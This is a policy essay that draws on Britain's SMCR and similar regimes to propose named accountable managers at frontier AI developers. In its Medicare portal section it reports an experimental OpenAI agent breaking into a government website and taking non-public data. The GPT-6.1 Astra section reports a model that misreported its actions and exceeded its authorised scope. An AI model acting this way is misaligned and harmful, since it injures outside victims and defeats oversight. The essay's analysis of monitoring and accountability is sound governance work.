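By the time a regulator fines a company, the executives who made the decision being punished may have left with their bonuses. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) lets financial regulators take action against those executives as well as the company. It is unusually thorough and has a ten-year record to examine. Rules in other industries are less demanding. American law makes chief executives sign their company's accounts, airlines must name one executive responsible for safety, and in English building law the "accountable person" can be a company.

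### Why Parliament wanted named managers

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) traces the SMCR to two scandals. Taxpayers had to rescue several British banks in the financial crisis of 2007–08. In 2012, regulators found that Barclays had tried to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used in loans and contracts around the world. Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards that July, with the MP Andrew Tyrie as chairman.

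The commission's final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to decisions made by committee. HBOS, for example, had needed about £20 billion from taxpayers, yet the regulator had fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending and paid £500,000 in 2012.

Regulators already vetted senior bankers, but often could not tell which banker was responsible for what. The commission wanted each important responsibility assigned to someone the regulator could identify before anything went wrong. Parliament put most of the commission's proposals into the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013.

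The regime began on 7 March 2016 with 811 banks, building societies and credit unions. It expanded to 546 insurers in December 2018 and about 48,000 other firms a year later, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The FCA runs the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and banks and insurers answer to both.

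### What a bank has to do

The regulators keep a list of senior posts, called senior management functions. It includes the chief executive, the chair, the heads of finance, risk, operations and internal audit, and the chairs of the main board committees. Before filling one of these posts, a bank must satisfy itself that the candidate is "fit and proper". It looks at the person's honesty, competence and financial soundness, checks for a criminal record, and asks previous employers for references. Then it applies to the regulator, which makes its own assessment and can refuse.

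In the 2024–25 financial year, the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA approved 5,264. Approvals used to take so long that posts stayed empty for months. *PS12/26* (2026) reports that the PRA's median decision time fell from 62 days in winter 2024–25 to 28 days a year later.

The bank sends the manager's statement of responsibilities with the application. The statement must include any "prescribed responsibilities" the manager holds. The regulators publish a list of these, such as preventing financial crime, and the bank must assign each applicable one to a senior manager. The bank also draws up a management responsibilities map, a single document that shows its reporting lines and how all the statements fit together. If two managers each believe that the other is in charge of a computer system, the map should show the gap.

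Some staff below the senior managers, such as traders and financial advisers, could still do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The regulator does not approve them, but their employer must certify every year that they are fit and proper. About 139,000 people held such certificates in June 2025.

Conduct rules apply to almost everyone except ancillary staff. They require people to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, and to be open with regulators. Senior managers must follow four more rules. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and to make sure it complies with regulation. When they delegate, they must choose a suitable person and oversee the work. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

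The FCA requires less of small firms than of large ones. A small firm may have only one or two senior managers, while an "enhanced" firm, such as an asset manager with more than £65 billion under management, has nearly as many duties as a bank.

### Who has to prove what

A senior manager can also be liable for a breach by the firm, under what regulators call the duty of responsibility. Skillcast's *What is SMCR Duty of Responsibility?* locates it in section 66A(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA must prove four things:

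1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that post could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

The statement of responsibilities largely settles the third point, where investigations of bankers had tended to fail, so the dispute is then about the fourth.

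The commission wanted managers to carry the burden of proof on that point, and the 2013 Act originally made a manager guilty unless she could show she had taken reasonable steps. Ministers then decided to extend the regime to thousands of small firms and thought a reversed burden would be disproportionate for them. Parliament removed the reversed burden in 2016, before regulators had used it against anyone. The change matters most when records are poor. If the surviving evidence is evenly balanced, a manager is now cleared, whereas she would have lost under the original Act.

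In practice the difference is smaller than that. The law firm Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that the FCA has to show the failure, but that managers will still need evidence of what they did. A manager who kept no notes of the questions she asked will struggle to answer a regulator that has the firm's emails. The test is how she ran her area, so she can pass it even if the result was a disaster. The PRA also considers how long she had been in the post and how much time she had to act.

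### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The 2013 Act also created a criminal offence, in section 36, for senior managers of banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. A manager commits it by taking or agreeing to a decision that causes the institution to fail, or by not trying to prevent the decision. The prosecution must show that the manager knew of the risk of failure at the time, and that the manager's conduct fell far below the standard reasonably expected of someone in that position. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

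Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for the British offence of causing a bank to fail. Few British banks have failed since 2016, and the offence would be hard to prove even after a large failure. Banks usually collapse after many decisions by many people, and a prosecutor must show that a particular decision caused the collapse. The prosecutor must also show that the executive knew of the risk, which protects an executive who never asked about it. The duty of responsibility works better against such an executive, because a reasonable manager would have asked. An executive who read the warnings and went ahead is easier to convict, so the offence may give some managers a reason to avoid written warnings.

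The offence also depends on luck. Two chief executives could take the same reckless decision, and only the one whose bank failed would be guilty.

### Barclays and TSB

The regime's best-known case involved Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. In 2016 the bank received anonymous letters criticising a recently hired senior employee whom Staley knew. Staley asked the bank's security staff to help him find out who had written one of them. The regulators concluded that he had a conflict of interest and should have left the matter to others. In 2018 the FCA and PRA jointly fined him £642,430 (GRIP, *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*). Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000.

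Staley broke a rule requiring due skill, care and diligence, which applies to junior staff as well. Neither that case nor the FCA's later one against him tested whether regulators could hold an executive responsible for mistakes in the department he ran. The later case concerned a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the resulting ban from senior posts in finance but reduced his fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million.

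The case of Carlos Abarca is closer to what the commission had in mind. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it moved their accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB did not return to normal operations until December.

TSB's sister company Sabis had built the platform and was going to run it. Before the move, Abarca got written confirmation that Sabis was ready. The PRA found that much of this confirmation described what Sabis expected to do, and that Abarca had not done enough to check whether Sabis and its own suppliers could do it. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million in fines.

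The decision helps clarify what "reasonable steps" means. A manager may rely on other people's work, but he has to notice when an assurance is only a forecast and ask for evidence. But the decision took five years. By then Abarca had left TSB, and managers at other banks had gone through many similar projects without the PRA's reasoning to guide them.

The PRA alone brought the case against Abarca, and it did so under a conduct rule for senior managers, so the case does not count as a use of the duty of responsibility. By May 2026 neither the PRA nor the FCA had brought a case under that duty, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*. The lack of cases matters less because the conduct rules also require reasonable steps, and a regulator can often choose between the two. But the law firm Ashurst found that by late 2024 the FCA had not used the three conduct rules on managerial oversight either.

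### How often regulators punish managers

The available counts of FCA investigations involving senior managers come from freedom of information requests. The FCA had opened 34 by September 2020. Through a later request, the consultancy Bovill found 64 investigations and one enforcement action. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* describes this as a rate of 1.5%. That figure understates the risk to a manager under investigation, because more than half of the cases were still open.

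City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* gives a more recent count of 68 investigations since 2017. The FCA had closed 35 and issued final notices to two people. If both notices came from closed cases, about 6% of those cases ended in a formal sanction. The FCA has since issued final notices against Staley and others, but the total is still very small for a regime that covers nearly 50,000 firms.

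Many FCA investigations of senior managers have little to do with oversight. At one point the FCA had 47 such cases open, of which eight concerned pension advice, eight concerned honesty, integrity and reputation, and the rest ranged from conflicts of interest to money-laundering controls (Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality*). By October 2024 the number of open cases had fallen to 21, according to Ashurst.

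Regulators put far more effort into checking managers before they start than into investigating them afterwards. The FCA approves more than 5,000 appointments a year, while there were only 68 investigations in seven years, or about ten a year. This may be sensible, since refusing a candidate prevents harm that a fine could only punish. But a candidate's past is a poor guide to whether she will supervise a particular project properly.

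Regulators say the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A low number of fines could mean that managers are being careful. It could also mean that breaches are common but hard to prove, or that regulators prefer to settle with the firm. The argument for the regime therefore has to rest on evidence about how managers behave rather than on the number of fines.

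### Whether managers behave differently

Most of that evidence is opinion. In the PRA's own evaluation, published in December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The PRA's *CP18/25* (2025) summarises the 140 responses the regulators received when they asked for views again in 2023. Among respondents, 88% agreed that the regime made it easier to hold individuals to account, 82% felt that individual accountability supported sound firms and good conduct, and 75% thought the fitness tests helped firms to appoint qualified people.

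These figures are weak evidence. People choose whether to answer a consultation, and many of those who did worked for firms that the PRA and FCA supervise. A bank has little to gain from telling its regulator that its managers' conduct has not improved. The surveys had no comparison group, and the 2023 questions mostly asked whether the rules were useful, not whether anyone had changed what they did. The 88% figure is especially hard to interpret because regulators had almost never held an individual to account for poor oversight.

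Several firms told the Treasury that candidates from abroad, particularly Americans, were reluctant to take British posts because the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) would hold them personally accountable. That suggests some executives take this accountability seriously, though the regime may also drive away good candidates. In *The SMCR, five years on* (2021), David Rundle thought clearer responsibilities had been a sobering incentive for many senior managers, but that any improvement in firms' cultures was arguable.

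Better evidence that personal liability can affect bankers comes from a very different setting. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors if the couple married after the laws took effect. Bankers in these marriages therefore had less to lose if their bank failed. The researchers found that banks run by these men borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

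The comparison is convincing because the date of a banker's wedding probably had little to do with his appetite for risk. But those bankers stood to lose much of their family's wealth whenever the bank failed, while a modern British manager faces a small chance of a fine and perhaps a ban, and only if a regulator can prove that she acted unreasonably.

Researchers could do a similar study of the SMCR because it started at different times in different industries. They could compare complaints, breaches or losses at banks, which joined in 2016, with those at investment firms, which stayed under the old rules until December 2019. They would have to account for other changes, such as the new rules on pay and capital that banks faced in those years.

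### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators consulted on changes to the regime, aiming to halve its burden on firms. In April 2026 the regulators made the changes they could under existing law, with a few more following in July. For the rest they need Parliament to pass the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which ministers introduced in May. In October the regulators published proposals for using the powers the bill would give them, and their consultations close on 22 January 2027.

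| Subject | Rule before April 2026 | Rule now | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling senior posts | The regulator approves every appointment | No change | The firm vets some managers itself and notifies the regulator |
| Temporary cover for a senior post | 12 weeks, including the time for approval | 12 weeks to submit an application | 18 weeks to submit an application |
| Statements of responsibilities | The firm sends each significant change to the regulator | The firm has up to six months and sends only the latest version | The firm keeps them up to date and supplies them on request |
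| Annual certificates for other staff | The firm issues them each year | An email is enough | None |

The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) also extended the validity of criminal records checks from three months to six. In return for the flexibility on temporary cover, people who fill a senior post without approval must now follow the senior managers' conduct rules.

The government dropped a proposal to change the law so that regulators could shorten the list of senior posts. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) explains that lawyers had concluded regulators could already do so.

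The largest change would be ending certification. The FCA estimates that complying with the regime costs £434.5 million a year and expects its proposals to cut this by about 53%, or £230 million. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) attributes £133 million of that saving to abolishing certificates, or roughly £960 a year for each certified person. Many firms told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality, though a small minority thought it strengthened accountability among staff below the top level.

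Under the change to approvals, the regulators would still approve the chief executive, the chair and the heads of finance, risk and operations. They would keep the head of operations on the list because of the dangers from AI and cyber incidents, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Firms could appoint the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk and audit committees after their own checks, unless the regulator had serious concerns about the firm. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval.

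These posts are a strange choice, because the people who hold them are supposed to challenge the executives, and a badly run firm has the most to gain from appointing someone who won't. Some respondents warned the Treasury about unsuitable appointments made under internal pressure, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* made a similar point. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) notes that the regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk. The managers would still have the same duties and face the same penalties, but regulators rarely impose those penalties, so the check on appointment matters more than it seems to.

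The plan for statements of responsibilities has a similar weakness. If firms keep all the versions themselves, an investigator will depend on the firm's records to learn who was responsible on the day of a breach. A regulator that already holds a dated copy doesn't have that problem, and storing one costs very little. Firms complained that they had to send in a new version whenever someone's reporting line changed or a colleague covered a short absence, but requiring new versions only for important changes would deal with that.

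The regulators aim to publish final rules by the end of June 2027. The reforms would keep the duty of responsibility and the senior managers' conduct rules. The complaints that led to the reforms were mainly about paperwork and delay, and the Treasury found broad support for individual accountability itself.

### Three simpler designs

| Design | Who answers | What they must do | What may follow from failure |
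|---|---|---|---|
| UK Building Safety Act 2022 | The owner or body responsible for repairs, often a company | Manage fire and structural risks and write a safety case report | Orders, fines or prison, and loss of control over the building |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act 2002 | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify the accounts and the controls behind them | Loss of bonuses, fines, or up to 20 years in prison |
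| Aviation safety rules | One executive with final authority over operations | Make sure the safety management system works, and pay for it | Usually action against the airline |

**Building safety.** The Building Safety Act followed the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017. In England, the Act applies to occupied residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Each building has at least one accountable person, who owns the shared parts of the building or has a legal duty to repair them. If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person.

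The accountable person must assess the risks of fire spreading and of the structure failing, and take all reasonable steps to control them. The principal accountable person must write a safety case report that sets out the assessment and those steps. The Building Safety Regulator calls in the reports when it assesses each building to decide whether to issue a certificate. Residents of existing buildings stay in their homes in the meantime, so the regulator relies on its orders and the threat of prosecution. A breach that puts people at significant risk of death or serious injury can lead to up to two years in prison. In serious cases, a tribunal can put someone else in charge of the building.

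This is the closest of the three to combining a safety case with a named person, but that person may be a property company. A company cannot go to prison, but its directors can if the offence happened with their consent or connivance or through their neglect. A prosecutor therefore has to work out afterwards who did what, which is the difficulty the banking commission wanted to remove. An earlier version of the bill would have required a building safety manager to run each building day to day. Ministers removed that post in 2022 because leaseholders would have had to pay for it.

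**Company accounts.** Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report, stating that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. Section 906 makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

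Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud of about $2.7 billion, and five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said that they had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. An executive who signs can still claim ignorance as a defence when the offence requires knowledge. But having to sign makes executives ask questions beforehand, and many chief executives now require the managers below them to sign certificates of their own. These certificates can make managers throughout a company more careful, but they can also spread the blame among them.

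Section 304, a milder provision, has been easier to use. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses and profits on share sales from the year after the false accounts appeared. The regulator doesn't have to show that they took part in the misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although nobody had accused him of involvement in the fraud. Without proof of fault, it is easier to justify taking back money that an executive arguably should never have received than to justify a prison sentence.

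American airlines must name an accountable executive, and British and European rules have a similar post called the accountable manager. The American rule requires someone who has final authority over the airline's operations and controls the necessary money and staff, so a safety director who has to ask someone else for a budget does not qualify. The accountable executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the airline's safety performance, and orders improvements where it falls short.

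The rule mainly organises the company. It creates no special penalty for an executive who does the job badly. The regulator normally fines the airline or restricts its certificate, so the executive's incentive is the risk that the airline might have to stop flying.

Until 2024 the American rule did not cover aircraft manufacturers, so Boeing had no legal duty to name such an executive when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Prosecutors charged one person, a technical pilot who had dealt with the aviation regulator about training, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Later that year Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million to settle the securities regulator's civil claim that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety, without admitting wrongdoing.

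## Naming responsible managers in an AI company

A law on frontier AI can make developers decide in advance which executive is responsible for what, which Boeing did not have to do before the 737 MAX crashes. The law has to start with the decisions that could lead to a catastrophe and identify who makes them. Copying a bank's list of senior posts would not be enough, because banks don't train frontier models or decide how much of the internet an unreleased model can access.

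### Seven responsibilities

At a large developer like Alder, the division could look like this:

| Responsibility | Who could hold it | Authority the post needs | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or resuming a large training run | Head of research | To refuse or stop a run | Computing for smaller trial runs, and engineers to test containment |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Chief technology officer | To decide what a model can reach, and to cut it off | Monitoring staff and the computing they need |
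| Release | Head of product | To delay a launch after the company has announced a date | Time in the schedule for late tests and repairs |
| Model security | Chief information security officer | To refuse access to anyone, including senior researchers | Security engineers and separate hardware |
| Evaluation | A head of evaluation outside research and product | To test any model with its filters off, and to report to the board | A fixed share of computing, and money for outside testers |
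| Incident response | Head of security operations | To pause systems and warn victims without further approval | Staff on call at all hours, and a reserve for large investigations |
| Signing the safety case | Chief executive | To refuse to sign, and to overrule any of the others | An independent reviewer |

The head of research already decides which training runs go ahead, so she should answer for them. If Alder could name a compliance officer instead, the statement of responsibilities would list someone who heard about each run after it had begun. But the head of research also wants her runs to succeed, so the head of evaluation should not report to her.

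Responsibility for internal use is the easiest to overlook. A release has a date and usually a meeting at which somebody approves it, but employees can start using an unreleased model the day it is ready, and engineers can connect it to the internet for a test without asking anyone senior.

Incident response can cost far more than a department head can normally spend. In early October 2026, OpenAI was paying more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, a year of searching would cost over $180 million. A manager who needed the finance chief's approval for each week of such a search could not fairly be held responsible for how long it took.

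The chief executive should sign the safety case because it depends on everyone else's work, and only he can move money and people between teams. He may rely on the other managers' written assurances if he checks what they are based on. Birch, with 60 employees, would have to give several responsibilities to the same person. It should still keep responsibility for evaluation separate from responsibility for release, by hiring an outside firm if necessary.

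### A head of safety who cannot stop a release

Many companies would prefer to name a single head of safety. Suppose Alder does this, and its head of safety advises against releasing a model because the tests are incomplete, but the chief executive releases it anyway. The reasonable-steps test should clear her, and punishing her regardless would penalize the only executive who objected. But the regulator can't act against the chief executive under the same rule, because Alder never named him.

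It is better for the law to name the people who make the decisions, and have the head of safety advise them, than to give her a veto. A veto would make her responsibility real, but the other executives might then stop thinking about safety and treat her approval as permission to do anything. The chief executive could also replace her with someone more agreeable. Anyone who overrules her or another named manager should have to do so in writing and take over responsibility for the result. If executives have to confirm in writing that they have read an objection, they will probably read it before proceeding.

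### A statement of responsibilities

This invented statement covers internal use at Alder.

> **Statement of responsibilities: Helen Moss, chief technology officer**
>
> Helen Moss is responsible for every use of an unreleased model inside Alder, including training and tests in which a model can reach the internet. She decides who may use such a model, which tools and networks it may reach, and how Alder monitors it. She may suspend any internal use immediately. Only the chief executive may reverse a suspension, and he must send his written reasons to the board and the regulator. She controls a monitoring team of 40 people and 5% of Alder's research computing, and may exceed both limits for 30 days during an incident. She is not responsible for the security of stored models, for tests of dangerous capabilities, or for warning outsiders about an incident. She must tell the head of security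 operations about any suspected incident within four hours of learning of it. She has delegated daily monitoring to the head of research operations, but she reviews his work every week and remains responsible for it.

If half of Alder's $12 billion research spending goes on computing, a budget of 5% of the computing spending would cost $300 million a year. The finance chief would more readily approve a smaller budget, but Moss could then say, perhaps truthfully, that she never had the means to monitor the models.

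The fourth paragraph matters because failures often happen where one manager's job ends and another's begins. Without the four-hour rule, Moss could know about a break-in for weeks while the head of security operations waited for somebody to tell him. But if the boundary is very detailed, each manager may stop worrying about anything on the other side of it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident is useful for trying out the reasonable-steps test because its dates are well documented. No named-manager rule applied to OpenAI, and this section does not assume that any individual there was at fault.

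A regulator using British rules would also have to prove that the company itself had broken a requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to tell the victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Suppose, then, that Australian law had already required developers to control their unreleased models and report incidents promptly, and that OpenAI had named one manager responsible for internal use of its models and another for incident response.

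OpenAI asked an AI agent to use published statistics to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account, which says the model was experimental, was not intended for release, and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. On 19 June, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Then, at around 4 or 5 in the morning Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and took both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

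The manager for internal use would have to explain decisions she made before that morning, including why a model without full safeguards had internet access, whether anyone had asked what it might do when a website refused its request, and who was watching it. She would not need to have predicted an attack on Medicare, and the regulator could not hold the July break-in at Hugging Face against her, because it came later. But OpenAI had already studied covert rule-breaking by its own models with Apollo Research in 2025, so she could not easily say that nobody had imagined a model exceeding its instructions. Her best evidence would be a record of restrictions that had worked in earlier trials, with a reason for thinking they would work for this model too.

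After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched earlier runs for similar behaviour. By 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, its security team had recorded the Medicare incident internally. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August.

The manager would have to show why the company hadn't noticed sooner. OpenAI had the records, but Information Age reports that the review covered billions of runs, and no team could have read them all. She could reasonably have searched the riskiest ones first, such as runs in which a model had internet access and kept trying after a website refused it. OpenAI has since introduced live monitoring that raises an alarm when a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae reports that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said this system let the company warn the state of New South Wales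 about another intrusion within 48 hours. That suggests live monitoring might have been feasible in June, but it doesn't prove that a reasonable manager would have had it then. American courts also generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, partly because doing so would discourage repairs.

**10 September.** OpenAI waited another 29 days before it told the Australian government. Kwon later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The manager for incident response could probably justify a few days on that ground, since a false alarm would waste the agency's time and make it less likely to heed the next warning. She would need a better reason for each further week, because other people could still use the hole in the portal. It would help her to have a dated log of what she didn't yet know, what she was doing to find out, and why she couldn't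 send a two-line warning in the meantime. She might also show that she was dealing with more urgent victims. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind.

She would also have to defend how OpenAI gave notice. Its security team sent an email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened it about 35 hours later. The team could easily have phoned the agency's head of security. But the Australian government caused some of the later delay, since the prime minister's office didn't learn of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

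The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's public account of 28 September lists credentials among what the model retrieved. If the two statements refer to the same material, the manager would have to show when she learned the truth and how soon she corrected the notice. Early warnings often contain mistakes, so a regulator that wants them should punish failing to correct a mistake far more readily than making an honest one.

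The chief executive might also have questions to answer. *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. If Altman knew about the incident by then, he would have to explain why he hadn't made sure the government knew, and if he didn't, the responsible manager would have to explain why Altman hadn't been told. Either might have an innocent explanation, for example that engineers had not yet confirmed the finding.

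On 6 October, Kwon told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". The company had already apologised for the access and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). These admissions concern the company and do not show that a particular manager acted unreasonably. Perhaps nobody had the job of warning foreign governments, in which case the fault would lie with whoever assigned the jobs. If regulators used corporate apologies as evidence against individuals, lawyers would stop companies from apologising.

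Altman declined to attend the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and Kwon flew in from the United States instead. OpenAI could choose who answered because no law had already determined who should. With a statement of responsibilities, the committee would have known whom to invite, and Kwon could have identified the questions that someone else should answer.

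### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and add it to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. A named manager could easily have defended that decision. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it still fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

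A manager responsible for that release would have had test results, a previous model to compare them with, and a deadline. If she had approved it, she would have had to explain why greater persistence outweighed two worse results. A regulator could have followed her reasoning in an afternoon. But internal use in June may have involved hundreds of smaller choices by engineers, none of which looked like a decision to let a model act freely on the internet.

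Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That bar did not apply to the model that got into the Medicare portal, because it was never going to be released. Yet OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public partly because it exceeded its authorised scope, and an agent did the same in June during an internal run. Naming a manager responsible only for releases would not have addressed the Medicare incident.

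OpenAI shelved the model even though no rule required it to name a responsible manager. This counts in the company's favour, and opponents of such rules could cite it. But the decision was voluntary, and OpenAI made it while governments and the press were watching closely. It is weak evidence of what a company would do under less scrutiny, with a rival about to release something better.

### Why British regulators have no separate post for AI

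British regulators have considered whether one senior manager should be responsible for a bank's use of AI. In October 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked in a discussion paper whether a prescribed responsibility for AI would help. Most respondents thought it would not, according to the regulators' summary, published a year later, and some asked instead for guidance on what "reasonable steps" means when a firm uses AI. The regulators did not create the new responsibility. They rely on existing posts, chiefly the heads of operations and risk, and on every other senior manager's responsibility for their own area.

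In a bank, it makes sense for the head of each department to be responsible for the AI models that department uses. The head of lending may use one model to decide who gets a loan, while the head of fraud prevention uses another to spot stolen cards. Each understands what a mistake in her area would do to customers. If a head of AI took responsibility for both models, the people who knew most about the harm would have less reason to prevent it, and the head of AI would answer for departments she did not run.

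A single post for AI would be even less useful at Alder, because everything Alder does is AI. The person holding it would either be the chief executive under another title or lack the power to do the job. The regulators are therefore right to object to one all-purpose post, but they are wrong to rely on existing posts, because no post on the bank list covers starting a training run or guarding a model's weights. An AI law needs several new responsibilities, each narrow enough for one person to carry out.

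### Objections to personal accountability

Critics worry most about scapegoating, and cases in other fields support their concern. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers stole data on 57 million people. He had arranged to pay the hackers through a programme meant for honest researchers. Jurors saw messages in which he discussed the payment with Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick. A statement of responsibilities would not have excused Sullivan's own conduct. But a law can prevent a company from putting forward only its middle managers, by requiring the chief executive's name on the safety case and barring any appointee who lacks the authority for the post.

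Personal liability also produces defensive paperwork. Managers may ask for a third legal opinion, or copy 20 people into every email so that nobody can say they kept quiet. British firms made similar complaints about certificates and statements under the SMCR. Some managers would instead keep their doubts out of writing. A law can limit the excess paperwork by requiring records of only a few large decisions. Getting managers to record their doubts is harder, though a missing record should count against a manager whose post required her to keep one.

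The **loss of talent**, already a complaint about the SMCR, is a more serious problem in AI than in banking, because fewer people can do the work and they can easily move. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* notes that the Australian government wants developers to train models in the country, partly to gain influence over them, and a harsh rule could keep developers away. But seven responsibilities at each of five developers would involve at most 35 people. Some candidates would welcome the written power to stop a run. Careful managers would also have much less to fear from a test based on reasonable steps than from one based on results. Nobody has measured how many good people such a rule would deter, so a legislature should treat the loss as real but of unknown size.

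Named-manager rules exist to solve the problem of **decisions spread over many people**. In the Medicare case, one person designed the task, another set the network access, and other staff chose what to monitor and who should hear about the result. Each may have behaved reasonably given what the others seemed to be doing. Naming one manager responsible for internal use gives her the job of checking that these decisions work together, and a regulator can ask whether she did. It does not make her the cause of everything that went wrong. When two people share a post, British regulators hold both accountable for all of it, which discourages each from assuming that the other is watching.

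**Parent companies abroad** weaken the rule. Australia could have required OpenAI's local office to name a manager, but that person would probably have had no say over a training run in the United States. Britain's SMCR has a post for executives elsewhere in a group who have significant influence over the British firm, and an AI law could similarly require the company to name whoever makes the decisions, wherever they work. But a government could not easily make someone abroad pay a fine or attend a hearing. Its main leverage is over the company's local sales. In Australia, that would work on a developer with many Australian customers but not on one with none, even though the second developer's agents can reach Australian websites just as easily.

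Some risks could not be foreseen by any manager, and the reasonable-steps test already protects her from liability for these. How far it protects her depends on how precisely she has to foresee the danger. The regulator will almost never succeed if it must show that she could have predicted an attack on a particular portal, and will nearly always succeed if it need only show that she could have predicted that a model might misuse the internet. Under a fair test, it would have to show that she could have foreseen the kind of failure that occurred in time to take a specific precaution. The safety case helps because a manager who has signed a list of known defeaters cannot later claim that one of them was unforeseeable. Each reported incident also adds to the risks that later managers should expect.

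Under this protection, there may be nobody to punish for the first catastrophe of a new kind, since every manager involved may have acted reasonably. Personal accountability can make people take more care with dangers they know about, but it can't replace a regulator's power to refuse a model whose risks nobody understands.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

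A board committee, an auditor and internal controls could all support a named-manager rule. The committee could approve each statement of responsibilities and hear from a head of evaluation whom the chief executive had overruled. The auditor could test whether named managers have the staff and authority they were assigned on paper, as Illinois's auditors will examine how a developer empowers its senior personnel. Internal controls would produce the records that managers need to defend themselves.

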